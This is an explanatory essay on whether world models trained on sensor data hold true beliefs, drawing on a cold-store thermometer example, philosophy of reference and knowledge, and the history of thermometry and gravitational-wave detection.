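# Do sensors and instruments make the beliefs of learning systems true?

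## What does it mean to ground a learned world model in sensors?

A world model is an AI system's learned model of its environment. It estimates the environment's state and predicts how that state will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun, a computer scientist who has started a company, AMI Labs, around the idea. He says the model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action you imagine taking. A robot with such a model can compare several actions before carrying one out.

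World models learn largely from sensor recordings, such as video, sound, the positions of a robot's joints, satellite measurements, and the output of laboratory instruments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text that people wrote. Many researchers expect this difference to affect how accurate a system's beliefs are, because a system that learns from the world itself should be less exposed to the mistakes in people's descriptions of it.

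In this report, a belief is a state of a learning system that represents the world as being a certain way and guides the system's predictions, reports or actions, whether or not the system is conscious. A belief is grounded in sensors when it depends on readings caused by the things it is about. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) use the term more strictly in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They reserve "grounded" for knowledge that an organism gains through open-ended interaction with its surroundings, as opposed to input it takes in passively. Philosophers distinguish further senses.

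### One belief, from the air to the display

Suppose a robot must use a thermometer and a camera to judge whether a cold store in a food warehouse is below 5 °C. Its report is the last in a series of steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

The chain starts with the state of the world, in this case the air in the store, which may be 3 °C next to the cooling unit and 7 °C by the door. If the thermometer hangs next to the cooling unit, the robot can be wrong about the milk by the door even if all its parts work properly.

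The thermometer is the physical sensor, a small component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. Such components age, and after some years this one might read 1.5 °C too low, displaying 4.2 °C when the air is at 5.7 °C.

The robot's computer receives a reading, meaning the signal that a sensor delivers rather than the fact people take that signal to show. If the wireless link drops out and the software repeats the last number it received, a reading of 4.2 may describe the store as it was an hour ago.

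The encoder, a learned part of the model, turns the reading and the camera's images into a latent state. Errors at this step come from the training data. If frosted walls always appeared with cold air in the recordings, the encoder may map frosted walls to a state in which the store is cold. But frost can stay on a wall for a while after somebody has left the door open and the air has warmed.

The latent state is the model's internal estimate of what it does not observe directly, such as the temperature on shelves that no sensor reaches. This estimate carries over from one moment to the next, which helps when the camera fogs up. It can also cause errors when the compressor fails, because a model whose training recordings contain only slow warming may hold its estimate near 4 °C while the air climbs to 8 °C.

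The last step is the report or action. The latent state might imply a 60% chance that the store is below 5 °C, but the display shows only "below 5 °C" and omits the 40% chance that it isn't.

A better thermometer would cure the drift and leave the other five errors where they were.

### Truth, reliability and two kinds of calibration

People often run four different virtues together when they call such a system accurate.

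Truth is a property of individual beliefs. The belief that the store was below 5 °C at two o'clock is true if the store was below 5 °C then, however the robot arrived at it. Somebody still has to settle whether "the store" means the average air or the warmest shelf. A broken chain can end in a true belief. If the air is at 2 °C, the drifted thermometer shows 0.5 °C, but the robot still correctly concludes that the store is below 5 °C.

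The reliability of a process is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, under stated conditions. The figure depends heavily on those conditions. Say the robot makes 1,000 checks in a normal month and is right in 970 of them, so its reliability is 97%. If the store really was below 5 °C on 970 of those occasions, a robot with no thermometer that always reported "below 5 °C" would do just as well, but all 30 of its errors would fall on the occasions when food spoils. So a reliability figure means little unless we also know how often the store was too warm and how often the robot was right on those occasions.

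Calibrating an instrument means establishing how its readings correspond to values of the quantity it measures. A technician can work out the correction for the drifted thermometer by putting it in melting ice, noting that it reads −1.5 °C instead of 0 °C, and repeating the comparison at other temperatures. The thermometer is then usable as long as someone applies the correction and the drift doesn't change.

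Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

P(belief is true | confidence = p) = p.

When the robot is 90% sure, it should be right 90% of the time. Its confidence can be well calibrated even if its instrument is not, and vice versa. A robot with a flawless thermometer may be far too sure about the shelves by the door. A robot with the drifted one may have well-calibrated confidence if somebody once compared its reports with a better instrument and it learned to give "below 5 °C" a low probability when the display shows 4.2. Calibrated confidence can also be useless. In the store described above, a robot that announced "97% sure" at every check would have perfectly calibrated confidence but would be no help on any particular afternoon. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of models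 for robots and vehicles, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still list the calibration of uncertainty among the field's open challenges.

### The model in symbols, and what training scores

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a compact formal definition. Write sₜ for the true state of the environment at time t, aₜ for the system's action and xₜ for the reading. The environment follows two functions that the system never has access to:

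sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

xₜ = g(sₜ)

In the cold store, f is the physics that takes the present temperatures and the robot's action (closing the door, say) to the temperatures a minute later. The function g covers everything between the air and the arriving number or image. The world model consists of two learned functions that face these:

zₜ = h(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f̂(zₜ, aₜ)

Here h is the encoder, zₜ the latent state and f̂ the transition model, which gives the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder takes past readings as well as the current one because a single reading often does not determine the state. For example, a photograph of a half-open door does not show whether the door is opening or closing.

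This version leaves out noise. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) sets out a probabilistic version, in which the encoder approximates a probability distribution over states given the history of observations. A figure like "60% below 5 °C" would come from that distribution. Other models have no explicit state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines a type that predicts the next observation directly from the history and the current action. Usage is looser still in robotics, where *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to video predictors and even to implicit predictive structure inside a large control network. That survey does not count a system that only generates plausible video as a world model. This exclusion seems right here, since a convincing video of a cold store need not contain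 any estimate of how cold this one is.

Training works on recordings of readings and actions. At each step the model encodes the history so far and predicts the next latent state. It then encodes the reading that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts h and f̂ to shrink the gap between the two. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write the quantity that many methods minimise as the average of

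‖f̂(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λΩ.

With only the first term, an encoder could make prediction perfect by mapping every reading to the same point, but the model would be useless. The second term prevents this collapse. Ω stands for an extra training signal, such as a requirement that the model can reconstruct the readings from the latent state, and λ sets its weight.

The true state s does not appear in that expression. This makes the method very convenient, because nobody has to note the real temperature of every shelf for every second of the recording. But it also means that training never directly scores whether the model's estimate of s is true. If a thermometer has always read 1.5 °C too low, a model trained on it can predict every future reading exactly, earn a perfect score, and still estimate that the store is below 5 °C when it is not.

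Some researchers think the indirect route still works. *WoW* (2025), a paper on learning world models through physical interaction, argues that its core objective, minimising prediction error over recorded transitions, compels a model to internalise physical laws, object permanence and causal relationships. "Compels" is too strong, because the objective favours whatever lowers the error on those transitions. Learning real physics is one way to lower it. Inferring coldness from frosted walls is another, and it may be easier to learn, but it fails when someone leaves the door open.

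Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it matches the environment by meeting two conditions. Different states of the environment must never share a latent state, and predicting forward inside the model must give the same result as letting the environment move on and encoding what follows. Low training error is evidence for the second condition on data like the training data, and weaker evidence for the first. None of the current models they tested solved its task by being faithful. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, likewise report predictions that stay visually fluent but drift from the true dynamics.

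### What current systems learn from

The phrase "trained on sensor data" covers very different kinds of data. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that the company pretrained from scratch to operate on text, images, video and 3D. The model combines its inputs into one spatial context and generates what comes next, including views of a scene that no camera captured.

Liber-0, a model for controlling robots, learns from video of people handling objects, recordings from a sensor glove that measures hand poses and trajectories, and robot data. LiberAI (2026), the company behind it, reports that after identical further training on robots, a model that had started on 10,000 hours of glove recordings outperformed one that had started on 2 million hours of web video. The company ran these tests itself and reported them in a press release, so they deserve some caution. If the result holds up,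 what the data measure can matter far more than how many hours of data there are. Video shows a hand closing on a cup, while the glove records how the fingers moved.

PAN 2, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, takes an opening scene and a written description of an action and predicts what follows as video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs observations from them, so that anyone can compare the prediction with what really happens. AMI Labs, by contrast, argues that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable, so its models predict only in the space of abstract representations and ignore details that no model could foresee. The learned encoder therefore determines which details count.

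These systems still use text. Atlas takes it as input, PAN 2 receives its actions in writing, and Pezzulo and colleagues point out that several robot-control models are built on a pretrained language model. So systems that learn from words and systems that learn from sensors differ in degree.

### The claim at issue

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from the results of their own actions, is the best-known advocate of the hope. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that language models have "no ground truth" because they learn what a person would say in a given situation, and nothing in their normal operation shows them whether it was the right thing to say. With a model of the world, he says, you predict what will happen and then see what happens.

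Patel objected that a language model does predict the next word, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next word is what the system ought to say, not what the world does in response. Patel is right that training corrects language models, but it corrects them against text that people wrote. If those texts share a mistake, training pulls the model towards it.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the same case from history. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles based on the results. An agent that cannot test its ideas against the world, they argue, becomes an "echo chamber of existing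 human knowledge". Their remedy includes a world model that the agent keeps updating as its predictions fail. They also count running code and observing the outcome as feedback of this kind, so the argument covers any test whose result people did not write, with or without cameras.

In a short note, Sutton (2001) argued that sensors alone do not give a robot a way to verify its knowledge. He described robots that used vision to recognise doorways and acted on the result. When such a robot failed to get through a "doorway", it did not detect the failure or use it to improve later recognition, so people had to do both. Sutton proposed attaching a test to each piece of knowledge. For example, a robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can check and improve its own recogniser for things to sit on.

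The claim is that text-trained systems hold false beliefs because nothing tests those beliefs against the world. A system with sensors can use its beliefs to make predictions, compare them with the readings, and revise whatever failed. On this view, false beliefs eventually lead to failed predictions, so the system sheds them.

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "sooner or later". Sutton's partial answer is that all knowledge is about the stream of sensations, actions and rewards, so comparison with the stream can test it. This is right for the belief that the thermometer will show 4.2 in a minute, which we can test by waiting a minute. But the warehouse manager wants to know about the milk, and a correct prediction of the thermometer reading doesn't settle that.

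## Does a causal link to the world make a belief true?

The drifted thermometer in the cold store still has a causal link to the air. When the air warms by one degree, the reading goes up by one degree. But its readings are 1.5 °C too low, so the robot can believe that the store is below 5 °C when it isn't. That belief is false even though it is about the store and was partly caused by the air there.

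Theories of meaning and reference try to explain how a state inside a machine comes to be about anything. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, deals with what makes a belief likely to be true, or good enough to count as knowledge. Most of the philosophical debate about grounding in AI is about meaning, but people sometimes quote its conclusions as if they also settled whether a machine's beliefs are true.

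### How a state comes to be about something

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean something to a system that handles them purely by their shape. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, so the reader never learns what any of them stands for. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language.

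His remedy was to tie the most basic symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. It lets a system judge how alike two views are, but not which views are of horses, because the shapes blend into one another. To pick out horses, the system needs a categorical representation, which comes from a detector that keeps only the features separating horses from whatever it might confuse them with. The word "horse" then names the things that set off the detector. A system that had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way could learn "zebra" from a description.

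Harnad was careful not to overstate what a sensor contributes. He wrote that an iconic representation no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. His detector can also easily be wrong. If the system encountered no donkeys while it was learning, the detector may well respond to the first donkey that appears, and the system will take it for a horse.

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols and explicit rules, but the same worry arises for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found that researchers were using "grounding" in five senses:

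- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, as the name "Paris" connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to sensory or movement representations in the same system, such as "football" to the sound of a ball being kicked.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
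- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, such as a database of medical rules.

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world. In the other senses, grounding ties representations to further representations, which leaves unexplained how those are about anything. For example, linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the sense that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

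In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to refer to a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke for carrying that information. Evolution did select some cells in the visual cortex for responding to edges, so such a cell misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge.

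Neither condition requires a camera or a body. To separate sensing from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network closely resembles a world model that learns from video. Its words would have far richer links to sights, sounds and movements than a language model's words have. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this sensorimotor grounding still does not amount to reference, because the network would have only recordings of other people's dealings with the world, much as a language model has only their writing. They grant that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, and this concession may matter more than the conclusion to anyone who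 cares about truth.

They also discuss existing systems such as CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. They see nothing in that training that gave CLIP's internal states the function of representing the world accurately. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. So they hold that images and bodies are not sufficient for reference. They think neither is necessary, because developers fine-tune chatbots on human ratings that reward true answers, which selects internal states for carrying information about the world. By 2026 they saw a more promising case in newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception, action and success.

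A weakness in the argument about chatbots is that human raters reward the answers they believe to be true, so a mistake that all the raters share earns the same reward as a true answer.

World models raise a related difficulty. Their training rewards them for predicting readings, or an encoding of readings, so it is unclear whether their latent states are about the air or only about the thermometer's display. Suppose the thermometer had already drifted when training began. If the state that goes with a reading of 4.2 is about the display, it is correct, but the robot has no belief about the air. If the state is about the air, it is the kind of belief the warehouse manager wants, but it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in the pixels, which suggests that prediction alone may not determine what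 the states are about.

Two readers of their summary raised a more basic objection. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity doesn't change this. He may be right about understanding, but a belief in the functional sense used here doesn't require any. Wojciech Kryszak asked how such a model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. Perhaps it doesn't. In that case even a thermostat can represent temperature, and being about the world is so easy to achieve that it would be surprising if it guaranteed truth.

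### Why grounding cannot rule out error

There is also a direct argument that grounding does not guarantee truth:

1. A state represents something only if it could misrepresent it.
2. A referentially grounded state represents something.
3. So a referentially grounded state could misrepresent what it is about.

Smoke with no fire nearby is not a mistake, because smoke does not represent fire. Likewise, a robot with no states about temperature would have no false beliefs about it. Grounding makes it possible for the robot to be wrong about the milk.

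The argument is valid, so any flaw must be in its premises. One objection is that some beliefs cannot be false. The belief that two plus two is four, for example, could not have misrepresented the numbers. A defender of the argument can reply that the system could have believed that two plus two is five, so the possibility of error belongs to its way of representing sums and not to every individual belief. The objection also doesn't apply to beliefs about the temperature of a cold store, because that temperature could always have been different.

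A better objection is that the selection condition already requires some accuracy. If training kept a state because it carried information about horses, the state must have carried that information at some point, so grounding does imply some past success.

A system can be grounded in the world without being very accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has a representational function, and point out that prey animals may often misrepresent the presence of a predator because a false alarm does them little harm. If a rabbit bolts at each of 100 rustles and only one is a fox, 99 of its alarms are false, but they are still about predators, and the habit keeps the rabbit alive. Grounding therefore implies that a link to the world once worked well enough for whatever evolution or training rewarded. That is some evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't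 show how accurate the system is or under which conditions.

### What would turn contact into knowledge?

A belief can be true by luck. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The man has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. The same thing happens in the cold store when the wireless link fails, the software keeps repeating 4.2, and the air happens to stay at 4.2 °C.

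Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives a military version. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building and using a data feed that is usually reliable. An adversary has replaced the feed with a fake one, which shows civilians in front of the building. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. The soldier's belief that civilians are there is true, and she has good reason to trust the feed, but we would hesitate to call her belief knowledge. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used such examples in 1963 to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

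Devitt sets out a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A belief tracks a fact when the believer would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. The soldier's belief fails this test because she would have believed the fake feed even if the street had been empty.

The drifted thermometer is a less clear case, because whether the robot's belief tracks the fact depends on how the store would most realistically have become too warm. The display reads 1.5 °C too low, so it shows 0.5 °C when the air is at 2 °C. If someone had left the door open and the air had reached 15 °C, the display would have shown 13.5 °C and the robot would not have believed that the store was cold enough. If the air had instead risen slowly to 5.5 °C, the display would have shown 4.0 °C and the robot would still have believed that the store was cold enough.

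David Armstrong used the thermometer as his model of perceptual knowledge in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). A thermometer is reliable when a law-like connection guarantees that if it reads T, the temperature is T. Armstrong held that, similarly, a perceptual belief is knowledge when something about the believer and the circumstances guarantees that if the believer holds it, it is true. The believer does not have to know about the guarantee, so the account can apply to a robot without assuming that the robot has a theory of its own thermometer.

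The comparison also shows where a causal link can fall short. The drifted thermometer follows a law too, since its reading is always the temperature minus 1.5. But Armstrong requires a law-like connection between the final belief and the fact, and the robot lacks one because it takes the reading of 4.2 as the actual temperature.

Fred Dretske made the idea of a good link more precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that s is F when

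P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Knowledge, for Dretske, is belief that such information causes or sustains.

Any reading depends on more than the thing it measures. The number on the display depends on the air, but also on the battery, the wiring and the age of the sensor. Dretske treats these other factors as channel conditions if they are in fact fixed, so that they have no real alternatives and generate no new information themselves. The reading then carries information about the air alone. If the sensor may well have drifted, however, a reading of 4.2 fits both air at 4.2 °C with a sound sensor and air at 5.7 °C with a drifted one. The probability that the store is below 5 °C falls short of 1, and the reading does not carry that information. The receiver need not have checked the channel conditions,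 which only have to hold. (Validating an instrument is how people find out whether they do.)

On Dretske's account, a link to the world would make a belief true, because nothing can carry the information that the store is below 5 °C unless the store is below 5 °C. But this follows from his definition of information, which requires truth, so it is still uncertain whether a particular thermometer supplies information in this sense. Noise also means that real sensors almost never make anything certain, so on a strict reading they would carry hardly any information about exact values.

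Alvin Goldman's reliabilism is less strict. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he proposed that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Such a process can sometimes produce false ones, so a justified belief can be false. Engineers rate sensor systems in a similar way, and a sensor can be good even if it sometimes fails.

It also faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. The process that produces a belief can be described more or less broadly, its reliability depends on the description, and it is unclear which description to use. The robot was right in 970 of its 1,000 checks. Suppose that in 900 of them the display was well below 5, and the robot was right 899 times. In the other 100 the display was close to 5, and the robot was right 71 times. If the display now shows 4.2, the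 process behind the robot's belief is 97% reliable if we count all the checks, but 71% reliable if we count only those where the display was close to 5. If we describe the process so narrowly that it covers only this check, its reliability is either 100% or zero.

Philosophers have not agreed on a general answer. A warehouse manager needs only a local one, because the decision about the milk arises when the display is close to 5, and the 71% applies to those cases. But someone still has to choose the conditions, because the causal link does not determine them.

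### The same readings in a simulated world

Engineers could copy the robot's software onto a computer and feed it exactly the readings that the robot receives in the warehouse. The encoder's output depends only on past readings and actions, so the two systems would have identical latent states at every step. If there is no cold store where the computer is, the robot seems to have true beliefs and the copy false ones, though no test of their internal processing could tell them apart.

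Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised a case of this kind against reliabilism in 1983, with a deceiving demon in place of a computer. They argued that the victim reasons just as well as we do, so it seems wrong to call the victim's beliefs unjustified merely because the process yields falsehoods. For sensor systems, I think most users would side with reliabilism, because they care whether the milk is cold, and a system that reasons perfectly from false readings is no use to them.

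David Chalmers offers a different reply, most fully in his book *Reality+* (2022). Suppose a being has spent its whole life in a simulation. Its word "table" has always referred to digital objects, because those objects caused it to use the word. When it thinks there is a table in front of it, there is one, made of bits. On this view, the being is mistaken about what its world is ultimately made of, but most of its everyday beliefs are true.

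The reply relies on the same causal links as theories of reference, so it depends on the system's history. A model that had learned only in a simulator could have true beliefs about a simulated store. The copied software learned in a real warehouse, so its states are presumably still about real stores, and its beliefs are false. Ordinary mistakes are also possible inside the simulation, since a simulated thermometer can drift. Even a true belief about a simulated carton of milk would be of no use to the manager.

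### Does a system need senses at all?

Even if sensors can't guarantee truth, truth might still require them. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, argues that thought, at least, is possible without them. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. His simplest example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes.

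Chalmers says we can conceive of such a system, so we should accept that it is possible unless there is a reason to reject that inference. He considers several possible reasons. One is the view that sensory experience partly constitutes every concept, which he finds plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is the view that every thought depends on the thinker's relations to their surroundings. He accepts this for some concepts, such as "water", but sees little reason to extend it to "plus".

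A skeptic could say that conceiving of a machine is weak evidence that anyone could build it. But even if Chalmers is right, his example concerns beliefs that a thinker can check by proof. A pure thinker can't prove what the temperature of a cold store is, because the temperature could have been different. Facts like that require some connection to the world, though whether the system needs its own sensors remains open.

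In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that a causal link to the world does not make a belief true. They respond to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns to predict the islanders' messages but has never seen anything on land, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot understand what the messages mean. Gomes and Shyam reply that knowledge does not require direct causal contact with the things it is about. Existing knowledge can be evidence for more knowledge, just as observation can, and people have spent centuries writing down the results of their experiments and research.

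People regularly think and talk about things they have never encountered directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, and Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives those of Napoleon, electrons and black holes. Rhee adds that a historical chain from a name back to its bearer does not explain how a model selects the right associations in context, such as when it must distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A model could have the chain intact and still confuse the two cities.

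Gomes and Shyam are right that text can pass on knowledge, but it passes on errors in the same way. Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 partly because errors build up along a chain. If each of ten successive retellings is right 95% of the time, and no error cancels another, the final version is accurate only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Printed text is easier to copy faithfully than gossip, and independent witnesses can correct one another. Still, ten books that all rely on one mistaken observer add nothing to that observer's evidence.

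For many facts, there is no better source than written testimony. If the robot was switched off last Tuesday, the only record of the temperature may be a clerk's handwritten log. A camera can photograph the page, but the system still has to read it and rely on the clerk. Much of history is like this. Instruments can expose a forged letter from one of Napoleon's officers by dating the paper and analysing the ink, but no sensor can now record the conversation the letter describes. A system that accepted only what its own sensors could confirm would avoid some false beliefs about the past but miss many true ones.

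Some evidence about what text leaves out comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, in which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. The human data came from two existing collections of ratings, the Glasgow Norms (829 participants) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 participants). The ratings include how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience what it refers to through sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university where some of the researchers work, the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

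The models resembled people most closely on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on features related to vision. This fits the idea that seeing supplies something that reading does not, but commercial models also differ in size and training data, so images may not account for all of the improvement. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the gap may have changed since.

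Xu and colleagues measured similarity to human ratings, not truth. A model may underrate how much people use their hands to handle a milk carton and still give the right temperature for storing milk, while a model that matches the human ratings perfectly may have no information about whether the milk in a particular store is cold.

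## How can anyone tell whether an instrument is right?

The technician who tested the cold-store thermometer in melting ice relied on the belief that melting ice is at 0 °C. People had to establish that belief too, with instruments that might also have been wrong. A system that learns from sensors relies on a long history of such tests, nearly all of which people carried out before the system was switched on.

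### From a reading to a measurement outcome

Measurement scientists call a reading, such as the digits on a display, an indication. A measurement outcome is a claim about the thing being measured, usually with a unit and an estimate of the uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against confusing the two, which is easy to do because both may be numbers. In the cold store, the indication is 4.2, and an outcome would be "The air around the sensor is at 5.7 °C, give or take 0.3 °C."

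Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of the measuring process. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes the central part of such a model, the calibration function, which relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible indications of the device, and outside influences such as humidity or a weak battery. An engineer can build this function by analyzing in detail how the device works, or by treating the device as a black box and recording what it shows under known conditions.

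Two engineers with different models can get different outcomes from the same indication. A metal measuring rod grows slightly in the heat, for example, so an engineer who corrects for this will report a different length from one who doesn't, even though they read off the same mark. Luca Mari, a measurement scientist whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, concludes that a measurement result reports "information that is meaningful only in the context of a metrological model". (Metrology is the science of measurement.)

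A simple calibration shows how much the model contributes. Suppose a new thermometer shows 1 in melting ice and 97 in the steam above boiling water. Its indication I has risen by 96 over 100 °C, or 0.96 per degree. If it rises evenly, then

I = 1 + 0.96T, so T = (I − 1)/0.96,

and a reading of 49 means 48/0.96 = 50 °C.

But the two baths don't show that the indication rises evenly. The curve

I = 1 + 0.96T + 0.001T(100 − T)

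also gives 1 in ice and 97 in steam, because the last term is zero at both ends. On this curve, a reading of 49 means about 47.4 °C. Nothing the technician has recorded so far favours the straight line over the curve, except that the line is simpler.

The calibration also depends on assumptions about the temperatures of the baths. Water boils at about 95 °C at an altitude of 1,500 metres. If the technician works at that altitude and records the steam as 100 °C, the formula will give 50 °C for a bath that is really at 47.5 °C, even if the thermometer is perfectly linear.

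The technician could decide between the line and the curve by putting the thermometer in a bath at exactly 50 °C, but would need some way of knowing that the bath is at 50 °C.

### How the first thermometers were possible

The people who made the first thermometers had no better thermometer to check them against, as a technician does today. They needed reliable thermometers to test a theory of temperature, but they could show that a thermometer was reliable only if they knew how temperature affects the fluid inside it. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination.

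The problem was also practical, because fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the ratio between those rates changes with temperature. Water is an extreme case. A water thermometer marked 0 in ice and 100 in steam would read roughly 27 in a bath where a mercury thermometer reads 50. Anyone comparing the two could see that they disagreed but couldn't tell which was wrong.

According to Tal, the physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly until people choose one as the standard, because only that choice gives a meaning to "equal steps of temperature". This avoids the circle, but it makes the choice of fluid look as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That doesn't fit the history very well. Tal points out that when scientists settled on the expansion of air in the mid-nineteenth century, they relied on detailed experiments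 about which thermometers gave reproducible results.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. He could test this without knowing any true temperatures. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed in ice and steam but differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because each kind of glass expands differently. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed much more closely.

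Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove one right, because two water thermometers made from the same glass would agree, both showing 27.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes the way out of the circle as successive correction. People first judged hot and cold by touch. They then built thermoscopes, devices that show warming and cooling but have no numbered scale, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. They could then use the thermoscope to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope stays at one level. Numbered thermometers refined the thermoscope in the same way, and better thermometers allowed more precise tests of theories of heat, which in turn led to better thermometers.

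A critic might say that this process produces beliefs and instruments that fit together, but that the beliefs could still be false. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, replies that the process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of all presuppositions. That seems fair, since nobody has such a starting point for anything else. But Chang's story is convincing because the beliefs and instruments could easily have failed to fit, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did.

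Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, and his colleagues offered a less historical answer in 1989. They imagined someone using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the test looks circular. But the experimenter can first calibrate it against a gas thermometer, which keeps gas at a constant volume and measures its pressure. A mistake about expansion would not make both thermometers wrong in the same way.

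Franklin's answer doesn't give measurement a foundation, because the gas thermometer needs support too. But it does make the problem manageable by reducing it to which mistakes the two instruments could share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about accuracy in general. Nobody can look up the exact true value of a continuous quantity, so people judge measurements by comparing them with one another. These comparisons would not reveal a bias common to all the measurements, as in ten thermometers from one faulty batch. The same applies to a robot that combines several sensors.

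### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

People had a rough sense of temperature before they had thermometers, but nobody can sense gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should ring very slightly as a wave passes. A passing lorry can also disturb a bar, so he looked for moments when two bars about 1,000 km apart responded together. He found far more of these than astronomers thought possible. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing.

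The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved, and in *Changing Order* (1985) he argued that their experiments could not have settled the matter. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. Which result is correct depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth.

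Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Weber's supporters could say that the other groups had built poor detectors, and his critics could say the same about his. Collins concluded that something besides the experimental results had to end the argument, including the physicists' judgements of one another's competence.

The second step is the weak one, because physicists can test a detector on something other than the disputed signal. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known energy into the bars and measured how well each apparatus picked them up, and Weber's method of analysis did worse than theirs. Collins replied that the test assumes the pulses resemble gravitational waves closely enough, which is itself a belief about gravitational waves. Weber did argue that his method suited the real signals better than the artificial ones.

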